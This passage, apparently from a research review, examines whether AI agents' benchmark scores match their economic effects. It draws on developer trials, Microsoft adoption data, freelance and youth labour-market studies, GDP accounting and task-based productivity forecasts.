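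Employers can't use one standard discount to estimate from a benchmark score how well an agent will do at other work, because the right discount varies widely between models. The judge's acceptance rate was about right for the older agents but almost three times too high for GPT-5.5. In METR's review, using maintainers' judgments instead of tests cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon by half and GPT-5's by about 95%.

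Rankings are also unreliable, though less so than scores. In METR's review, GPT-5 ranked second of five models on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' verdicts, because its code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models. Fable 5 rose from last place on Mercor's public tasks to first on its new ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is slightly negative, at −0.2. The other four models were within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks, so their order there meant very little. Fable 5's rise is harder to dismiss, because it had trailed them by about six points or more.

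A ranking is most likely to hold when the gap between models is wide and the new work is of the same kind. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but three points behind on the software benchmarks alone. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on their 206 new tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, but did badly in software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads Agents' Last Exam and is roughly tied for first on the index, so it is a sensible first choice for a firm with mixed work, though less so for a software company.

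A firm that wants to know how much of its work an agent can do has to test the agent on that work. If the people who normally approve the work graded the agent's results on 30 past jobs and accepted around 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. That is too imprecise for choosing between two leading models, though benchmarks can help with that choice. It may be enough to distinguish an agent that needs occasional correction from one whose work somebody has to redo.

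## What do workplace trials and labour markets show?

Coding agents appear to help software developers finish more work, though estimates of how much vary widely. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) reports no mass unemployment in the broad measures and describes AI as changing work faster than employment. The clearest job losses so far are among young workers in jobs exposed to AI and among freelancers. Nearly all the data end by spring 2026, when the best agents still failed about 95% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

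### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) compares two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

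The sample was small and the tools are now old, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because a lot of newer evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

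METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The saving across all ten tasks is 21.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures 5%.

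Other developers dropped tasks after METR assigned them to the no-AI group, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. A developer who runs several agents at once and does something else while they work can't easily say how long any one task took.

The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* exaggerates when it reports that METR could not repeat its study. METR did collect the data, and it believes that refusals to work without AI affect only a minority of developers and tasks. But the developers who refused are probably the heaviest users of agents, whose results would be the most interesting. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study would stop them from picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse.

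Surveys avoid the refusals but bring back the problem of self-assessment. VibeCodeHQ, a coding blog, reports a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers said that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey answers are inflated by as much, the real range is about 1.1 to 1.4. This correction is rough, because value and speed are different and people may judge the effect of today's tools more accurately.

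### Coding agents at Microsoft

Microsoft's records cover far more people. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the company's roll-out of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, from 5 January to 29 April 2026. They estimated how many pull requests the engineers who used either agent in the first week would have merged without it. They based this estimate on the output of engineers who never tried the agents, and on 461 days of earlier data showing how the two groups' output moved together.

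The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

The study's main weakness is that the agents were not assigned at random. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the roll-out had happened in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, which is close to zero, so the adopters weren't already pulling ahead in the autumn. But the test can't rule out that some engineers tried an agent in January because they had just been given a backlog of routine changes.

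A second analysis compares different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 50% more in weeks with five or more days of agent use than in weeks with none. Part of that difference probably arises because an engineer who spends the week on holiday or in meetings uses no agent and merges very little. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Their finding that Copilot CLI gave about twice the increase of Claude Code deserves particular caution, because the two tools reached different parts of the company in different ways.

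The 24% is also only the gain from adding agents, since Microsoft's engineers and the comparison group's colleagues had already used Copilot's code completion and chat for years. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised trial that measured the gain from introducing an assistant to developers who had none. Among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, the average gain was 26%, mostly among junior developers.

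### Why 45 times the code isn't 45 times the output

Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output, because ten small changes count for more than one large one. Code volume is worse. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that the code each engineer contributed per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If useful output had risen in proportion, one engineer could now do the work that took a team of 45 in 2024.

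Agents make code so easy to get that people ask for much more of it, including extra tests, throwaway prototypes and small tools used for one afternoon. Some of this code is valuable, but nobody would have paid an engineer to write much of it in 2024. Agents can also take more lines to do the same thing. Maintainers who reviewed agents' SWE-bench patches for METR rejected some working patches as too verbose, though those patches would have raised a count of lines.

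An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to review 45 times as much code with the same care. Engineers must therefore be reviewing code much less thoroughly than they did then, or AI must be doing most of the review.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

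The gains can still outweigh the extra time spent fixing bugs, depending on how much time bugs took up before. Suppose AI raises output per hour of development by 20% and doubles the time spent fixing bugs. If bug-fixing rises from 2% of working time to 4%, the team still produces about 18% more. If it rises from 15% to 30%, the team produces about 1% less.

The amount of AI a firm uses is also a poor measure of its output. The Next Web reports that Amazon dropped an internal leaderboard of token use, that Uber spent its AI budget in four months, and that both found more tokens didn't mean more output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Ranking staff by token use gives them a reason to leave agents running on work that nobody needs.

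### What firms report

Even a large gain in coding makes little difference to most firms. If engineers produce 5% of a firm's output, a 24% gain in their output raises the firm's total by only about 1.2%.

*Firm Data on AI*, a working paper that the US National Bureau of Economic Research released in February 2026, draws on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

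The answers cover all kinds of AI and mostly date from before agents were common. They are also estimates by people who may be unable to measure the effect, and a manager could easily miss a 1% gain. But a firm would have noticed if agents had taken over a tenth of its work.

### Young workers in America, all workers in Denmark

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, but pay changed little. Employment of experienced workers in the most exposed occupations held steady. The decline was mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist workers.

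The 16% decline is relative to employment of young people in less exposed jobs. If that employment had grown by 5%, employment of young people in the more exposed jobs would have fallen by about 12%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for shocks to each firm, so a company that stopped hiring altogether would not produce this result. But a company that cut only its junior programmers would, even if its reasons had nothing to do with AI. Some firms hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and might have cut back anyway. The result holds when technology firms are excluded, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The exposure scores can't show whether AI caused the cuts, because they measure what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers used it for.

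In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, first released in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

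The two results are easier to reconcile than they look:

- The Danish data end in 2024, and the American data run to September 2025. Both mainly concern chat assistants.
- Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who had jobs. A graduate whom no firm hires doesn't show up as a worker with lower earnings.
- The Danish averages cover all ages. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8% of the jobs in an exposed occupation (an invented figure) and lost 16% of them, total employment there would fall by only 1.3%.

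Danish employers may also have reacted differently from American ones. If AI caused the American decline, the effect is still small for the workforce as a whole, but serious for people looking for a first job.

### One freelance market, several measurements

Freelance markets should react early to AI agents because a client can cut labour by not posting the next job, while a firm usually has to stop hiring or dismiss someone. Upwork is an especially useful market to study because the Remote Labor Index took its job categories and most of its freelancers from there.

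The first studies covered the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes a study of 92,547 Upwork freelancers in which jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2%. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* covers another study, in which postings for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work by July 2023.

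Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, follow the market for much longer. Their sample is 49,610 freelancers who won at least one Upwork contract in 2022, and who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Each freelancer gets an exposure score, *E*, based on the share of tasks in their line of work that a language model could make at least twice as fast. Siddiq and Zhang scale it so that the most exposed category, translation, scores 1. They then estimate

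log(1 + contracts) = *β* + *ρE* + *λ*Post + *θ*(*E* × Post),

where Post is 1 from the last quarter of 2022 and 0 before. *λ* captures the change that affected everyone, and *θ* captures the extra change for the most exposed category. *θ* is −0.0725, which is where the headline figure of a 7.0% fall comes from.

| Most exposed category, relative to an unexposed one | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
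|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Weight of profile text, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Weight of the posted hourly rate | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The 7% fall is for translators. The average freelancer in the sample has just under a third of the maximum exposure, which implies a loss of about 2%. But the 7% understates the fall in contracts, because the formula uses the logarithm of contracts plus one to include the many quarters with no contracts. For someone who used to win two contracts a quarter, a 7% fall in contracts plus one means going from 2 contracts to 1.79, a loss of more than 10%.

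The sample also excludes freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. If they had lost the most work, the true fall is larger. Anyone who joined after 2022 is excluded too. If AI helped these newcomers take translation jobs from established freelancers, the established freelancers would lose contracts even if clients bought as much translation as before. The 7% is therefore a fall in demand for established freelancers, and the studies of job postings are better evidence that clients wanted less work done.

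To find out what clients look for, Siddiq and Zhang predict each freelancer's contracts from four parts of the profile: self-description, credentials, reputation on Upwork and price. They fit a model for every combination of the four, and each part's weight is the average amount it changes the prediction. The weights must add up to predicted demand, so falling demand automatically pulls them down, but the weight of price still rose. It had already begun to change before ChatGPT, but only by about a seventh as much.

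Siddiq and Zhang argue that AI makes freelancers' work more alike, so clients have less reason to pay for experience. Their other results, which SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises, fit this explanation. In the most exposed categories, the advantage of a strong profile had shrunk by 10.3% by early 2026, and cheaper freelancers won 7.9% more contracts than the trend predicted. However, the profiles and prices come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so clients may have seen different ones when they hired.

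### Fewer small jobs, bigger AI projects

Upwork's management said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year and postings across the market fell by 19.1%, so entry-level postings fell by about 13% relative to the market. A weak economy or a change in how clients label jobs could also affect these raw counts. But the $500 threshold is consistent with the Remote Labor Index, where the projects that agents completed at launch had earned freelancers an average of $231.

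The November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork seems more optimistic. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the study's main figures, which use data up to April. AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same line of work and the same month. Their hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, and the hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours. The AI-related projects were therefore larger but paid about the same per hour.

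Both companies have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork takes a fee on the projects. The comparison also can't show how much work has disappeared, because a client who now does a small job with ChatGPT never posts it. Suppose a market has ten jobs at $100 and ten at $1,000. If clients do five of the small ones themselves, the average budget rises from $550 to $700, even though freelancers earn $500 less in total.

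Upwork (2026) reports that $914 million of work still went through its platform in the third quarter, with a shift towards larger clients and more complex projects. Specialists who do those projects may be doing well while beginners in the same market can't find a first client.

### Demand and the automation rate

In March 2026, when Siddiq and Zhang's data end, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed about 4% of the index's projects. Contracts in the most exposed category had already fallen by almost 10%, so demand had dropped by more than the automation rate would suggest.

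One explanation is that the figures describe different work. The most exposed freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's study are translators and writers, while the index consists mostly of multimedia projects. The other is that a client doesn't need an agent that can finish the job alone. A shop owner who gets a usable product description from a chatbot after ten minutes of corrections has no reason to hire a writer, even though the uncorrected version would count as a failure on the index.

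By November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the projects. Neither Upwork study has data that recent. How much demand for freelancers falls also depends on how many clients use agents. If 30% of clients try an agent first and hire a freelancer whenever it fails, demand falls by about 12%. It could fall by less if cheaper work attracts new clients, or by more if clients accept results that the index's evaluators would reject.

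Siddiq and Zhang's method may have trouble measuring that fall. It compares exposed categories with unexposed ones, and their example of an unexposed category is audio and music production, where agents had some of their earliest successes on the index. Suppose translators' contracts fall by 20% and audio producers' don't change. The method would measure an effect of 20%. If translators' losses then grow to 30% and audio producers lose 20%, the measured effect shrinks to 12.5%, although both groups have lost more work.

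## Do AI agents show up in national statistics?

Spending on AI is easy to find in US national statistics, but higher productivity caused by AI is not. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The productivity figures here are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The latest figure for employees' share of income is from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and earlier figures are from FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), a table of official data.

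| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Growth in output per hour, annual rate | 4.9% | Highest since the third quarter of 2020 |
| Growth in output per hour over the past year | 2.4% | 2.2% a year on average since 1947 |
| Workers' share of nonfarm business output | 52.7% | Lowest since the series began in 1947 |
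| Employee compensation as a share of all domestic income | 49.6% | 49.5% in 1929, 50.9% in 1930 |

An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up one quarter's pace, so one strong quarter can look like a boom. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) puts growth in the last quarter of 2025 at only 0.2%. Over the year to the third quarter, GDP grew by about 2.2%. Output per hour must have grown at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the three quarters before its 4.9% jump.

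### What a data centre adds to GDP

GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in the United States, of which $30 million goes to American builders and suppliers and $70 million to foreign server makers. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $70 million and GDP rises by $30 million. Subtracting imports only removes the servers, which were counted in investment but made abroad.

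GDP would rise by the same $30 million even if the company never switched the servers on, so investment in AI isn't evidence that agents make anyone more productive. The revenue of AI companies isn't either, at least when they sell to other American firms. If a law firm pays $1 million for agents and produces nothing extra, the AI company's income rises by $1 million, the law firm's falls by $1 million, and GDP stays the same.

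In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve add up the contributions to growth from software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their estimates for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised growth:

| Quarter | Before imports | Net imports | After imports |
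|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| January to March 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

GDP grew at a rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and AI investment accounted for about a third of that growth. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, finds a similar share for the year to the second quarter. He attributes 50% of growth to technology investment on the broadest definition, 44% on a narrower one and 36% after subtracting imports.

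All these estimates include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as ordinary office computers. Epoch AI tries to remove it by attributing to AI only the computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. Even a perfect estimate of AI spending wouldn't show how fast the economy would have grown without the boom. Knightley finds that other business investment fell for six quarters in a row, and thinks technology spending displaced some of it. If so, growth would have been less than a third lower without AI.

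Rising share prices also add to GDP, because shareholders spend more. Knightley estimates this effect at about 0.44% of GDP, but his calculation treats the entire $33 trillion increase in household financial assets since late 2022 as a result of AI, which surely overstates AI's contribution.

### The task-share calculation

To estimate how much AI could raise productivity, economists often use a simple multiplication:

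gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

The share is weighted by how much the economy spends on each task. Suppose a country spends $1,000 on producing its output, and $46 of that goes on tasks that AI will help with. If AI makes those tasks 14.4% cheaper, the country saves $6.62, or about 0.66% of its costs.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He began with an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on those tasks is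 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives the 0.66% gain.

An effect of that size would be invisible in national statistics. Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, and has grown by 2.3% a year since. Multi-year averages can therefore differ by 0.8 percentage points, so an effect would have to be about that large to stand out. The table shows how Acemoglu's inputs would have to change to produce one.

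| Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| 4.6% | 50% | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| 4.6% | 100% | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.29 |
| 56% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 0.81 |
| 19.9% | 40% | 8.0% | 0.80 |

If agents take on only 4.6% of tasks, even doing the work for free would not save enough. If the saving is 14.4%, they would have to help with more than half of all work in the economy. The last row is more plausible but still demanding, because a 40% cost saving would require agents to cut the labour on every exposed task by about three-quarters, and by more to cover what firms pay for the agents.

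Even with better agents, the saving may be no larger than Acemoglu assumed. A client might try Claude Fable 5.2 first on an average Remote Labor Index project, priced at $633, and hire a freelancer if the result is unacceptable. If each attempt costs $150 plus $15 for checking, and the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, its 41.3% acceptance rate would save the client about 15%, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. An 80% acceptance rate would save about 54%.

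### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu's inputs predate agents. The 27% comes from experiments that tested chat assistants on writing and customer support, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. More recent work suggests that AI can help with far more than 4.6% of tasks. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play workers who use a chatbot, and estimated the time saved on each step of their tasks. They found that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations.

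A simulated worker may misjudge the job. But the same study found that people made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings, though some may have used other chatbots. If this pattern holds more widely, the share of tasks that AI could help with has grown much faster than the share it actually helps with, and the formula should use only the share it actually helps with.

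The assumed share of tasks that AI automates can greatly change the estimate. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues review other estimates that start from the tasks AI could do. In one, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate gains in total factor productivity of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many tasks firms can profitably automate and how quickly. The top of that range is almost 20 times Acemoglu's figure.

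The formula also covers only work that people already do. If agents help invent a drug that nobody could make before, the formula leaves out the gain because no existing task has become cheaper. This omission matters most for long forecasts, because a cost saving raises output once, whereas faster research could raise growth every year.

For very large savings, the formula can instead overstate the gain. Suppose AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 20% of spending. That saves 10% of all costs, but those tasks now make up only 11% of spending. Halving their cost again saves less than 6%, unless people buy much more of what has become cheaper.

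### Why a real effect could be late or missing

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe one reason the gains from a new technology can be slow to appear in national statistics. When a major technology arrives, firms have to reorganise before they can make good use of it, and statisticians count most of the cost of reorganising but little of what it creates.

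Suppose a firm has 100 employees and $10 million in sales. For a year, ten of them stop serving customers to tidy the firm's data, rewrite its procedures and train colleagues to use agents. Sales fall to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10%. But the work those ten people did has lasting value, and if statisticians counted it as a $1 million investment, measured output would still be $10 million.

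The next year, all 100 employees go back to serving customers, and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity rises 22%, although the firm produces only 10% more than it did at the start. Measured growth is first too low and then too high, which gives the curve its J shape.

Firms may now be putting staff time into reorganising around AI agents, an investment that national statistics miss. A weak productivity effect is poor evidence for this, because a technology that will never do much would look the same. If the explanation is right, firms' records should show a lot of staff time going into reorganisation, and the firms that began earliest should be the first to become more productive.

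Official statistics can also miss gains that have already occurred. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to do the same number of translations at half the price, its revenue halves. Unless the price index reflects the whole price cut, the agency will seem to produce less than before.

Free services are even harder to measure, because GDP counts purchases. Rubinton and Patro (2026) report in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that 55% of Americans used generative AI in August 2025, but Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2% to 3% of households pay for it. If someone drafts a letter with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200, GDP falls by $200, even though that person is better off.

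Even an effect that the statistics do count can be too small to distinguish from noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9% about a month later. Over the same month, its estimate for the full year went from 2.1% to 2.4%. Early in 2026, the bureau had raised its estimate of average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mostly because it had revised its data on hours worked. That 0.2-point revision is about three times Acemoglu's predicted effect of AI.

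A rough formula shows how long a steady effect would take to stand out. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point, and each year is independent of the last. The average over *n* years then has a standard error of 1/√*n* points. An effect of *e* points a year is statistically significant once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which takes

*n* = (1.96 / *e*)² years.

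For an effect of 0.8 points, that is six years. For Acemoglu's 0.07, it is almost 800.

### Did AI cause the recent growth in productivity?

Productivity has grown clearly faster since the end of 2019 than in the previous business cycle, and some commentators partly credit AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, attributes rising productivity and workers' falling share of output at least partly to AI adoption.

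A quick calculation shows this is possible. Rubinton and Patro report that 37% of US workers used generative AI in August 2025. If they saved 3% of their working time, as chatbot users in Denmark reported, and turned all of it into extra output, national output per hour would be about 1.1% higher. Spread over the roughly three years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.4 points a year, or half the difference between the two business cycles. The estimate is optimistic, though. The savings didn't show up in the Danish workers' pay, so much of the saved time may have added nothing to measured output.

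Timing is a problem for the AI explanation, because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT and even longer before agents were common. EY-Parthenon economist Gregory Daco argues that the gains mostly predate AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). He credits a decade of automation, capital spending and slower hiring by firms that had overhired after the pandemic.

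Comparing industries is a better test than the national average, since AI should help most where workers can use it most. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were already having a large effect, the gap in growth rates should have widened. Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a "buildout phase", in which investment comes before any broad effect on output per hour.

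The test could miss a recent or modest effect, and exposed industries may differ for other reasons. Still, it supports Daco's explanation more than Scheid's.

### Workers' shrinking share of income

If agents replaced employees on a large scale, income would move from wages to profits. Workers' share of income has fallen to a record low, but it was falling long before agents existed. Scheid puts the average at 62.4% in the 1980s and 55.5% since the start of 2020. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

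The think tank ITIF blames part of the decline in labor's share of income on housing. Domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, and between early 2015 and early 2026 rental income rose by 92% while wages and salaries rose by 68%. This helps explain why employees receive only 49.6% of domestic income, but not the record low of 52.7% in nonfarm business, because that measure leaves out owner-occupied housing.

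Over the past year, profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%, while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%. AI may have contributed without replacing any workers, since companies that sell chips and computing power can earn large profits with relatively few employees. To show that agents are responsible, one would have to find labour's share of income falling fastest in industries that use agents heavily, not just in those that supply them.

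### How far apart the forecasts are

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, expert forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was annual GDP growth of 2.5%, while government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast 2.0% over the medium run. The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progress were "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does the work as cheaply and reliably as they do.

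At the high end, Wan and colleagues cite a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could enable sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year. The last column of the table shows what each forecast would mean if it held for ten years.

| Forecast | Growth | GDP after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical medium-run forecast | 2.0% a year | 122 |
| Acemoglu | 0.9% to 1.6% more GDP after ten years | 123 to 124 |
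| Economists in the survey | 2.5% a year | 128 |
| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% a year | 141 |
| Amodei | 10% to 20% a year | 259 to 619 |

A survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that experts disagree about long-run growth mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. According to Karger and colleagues, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) instead attributes disagreement about growth mainly to disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

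In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If they became certain of it, their growth forecast would rise from 2.5% to only 3.5%, still 6.5 percentage points below the bottom of Amodei's range.

The forecasts therefore differ for different reasons. Acemoglu's estimate is lower than the other task-based estimates mainly because he expects firms to automate few tasks profitably within ten years. The economists forecast less growth than Amodei because they expect even very capable AI to spread slowly through the economy and to meet other limits. Growth of 10% or more would require a mechanism that the task-share calculation leaves out. In models that Karger and colleagues review, such growth occurs when AI automates both production and research, because more output then pays for more AI, which produces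 more ideas.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about tenfold since the survey closed, so the economists might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance. But this is much weaker evidence against their forecast of 3.5% growth in that scenario, because the forecast already assumes AI far more capable than today's.

The forecasts also differ in how soon anyone could check them. By the formula above, the extra half-point of growth that the economists expect would take at least 15 years to detect, since GDP varies more than productivity does. The extra 1.5 points they expect under rapid progress might be detectable within a few years, and growth of 10% would be unmistakable in the first year.

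## Why do benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects?

By November 2026, the best agent could finish about two in five of the Remote Labor Index's projects, but economists still couldn't find a clear effect of AI on national productivity. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. Two concern the tests, which may cover the wrong work or only the most clearly defined parts of a job. According to the other three, agents can do plenty of useful work, but their economic effect is limited because people rarely use them for it, because some tasks are still left for people, or because organisations change slowly.

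### Are the tests about the wrong work?

Agent benchmarks largely test programming, though most jobs consist mainly of other work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch using 43 agent benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to the job families and skills in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of the matches.

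Computing and mathematics account for 39.7% of benchmarking effort but only 3.5% of US jobs, according to Wan and colleagues, who cite a study by Wang and colleagues. The study's own text gives the share of jobs as 7.6%, but the lower figure looks right. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports that the study's chart shows 5.2 million workers in these jobs. If that were 7.6% of the total, the United States would have only 68 million jobs, less than half the real number.

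The benchmarks barely cover some kinds of office work. By the study's estimate, 88% of management tasks are digital, but management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark tasks. Law (70% digital) makes up 0.3%, and architecture and engineering (71% digital) 0.7%. The benchmark tasks also focus heavily on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and almost none involve dealing with other people.

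Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the work domains in the study, a figure consistent with 13 of O*NET's 23 job families. A family counts as covered if even one task matches, so 56.5% is not the share of all work covered, and it is a very poor guide to how well the benchmarks cover the work within each family.

If this mismatch were the main reason for the gap, AI's effects should be large in software and small elsewhere. The evidence only partly fits this. Software has some of the best-documented gains. For example, Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests after adopting coding agents. But that gain is modest for a field in which the best agents score above 90% on several tests. Outside software, some of the clearest losses of paid work are among freelance translators, although none of the 43 benchmarks is devoted to translation.

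The comparison with all US jobs also overstates the mismatch, because it includes physical work such as cooking and bricklaying that software agents can't do. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that by some measures about 35% of tasks in the US economy could be done remotely. If computing jobs can be done entirely remotely, they make up around 10% of remote-capable work, and benchmarks over-represent them about fourfold instead of elevenfold. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that software skills can speed up work in other fields. On Agents' Last Exam, for instance, agents often write scripts to do jobs that people do by hand in graphical software.

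Agents' Last Exam (Sun et al.) treats the gap largely as a problem of evaluation. In the short run, though, a better test can only reveal the gap. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%, much closer to AI's visible economic effect than scores on older benchmarks, but the new test didn't change anyone's output. A test can also cover a wide range of work and still mislead. GDPval has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, and models reached parity with its human experts within months, yet Epoch AI's Anson Ho pointed out in February 2026 that the economic effects were still muted.

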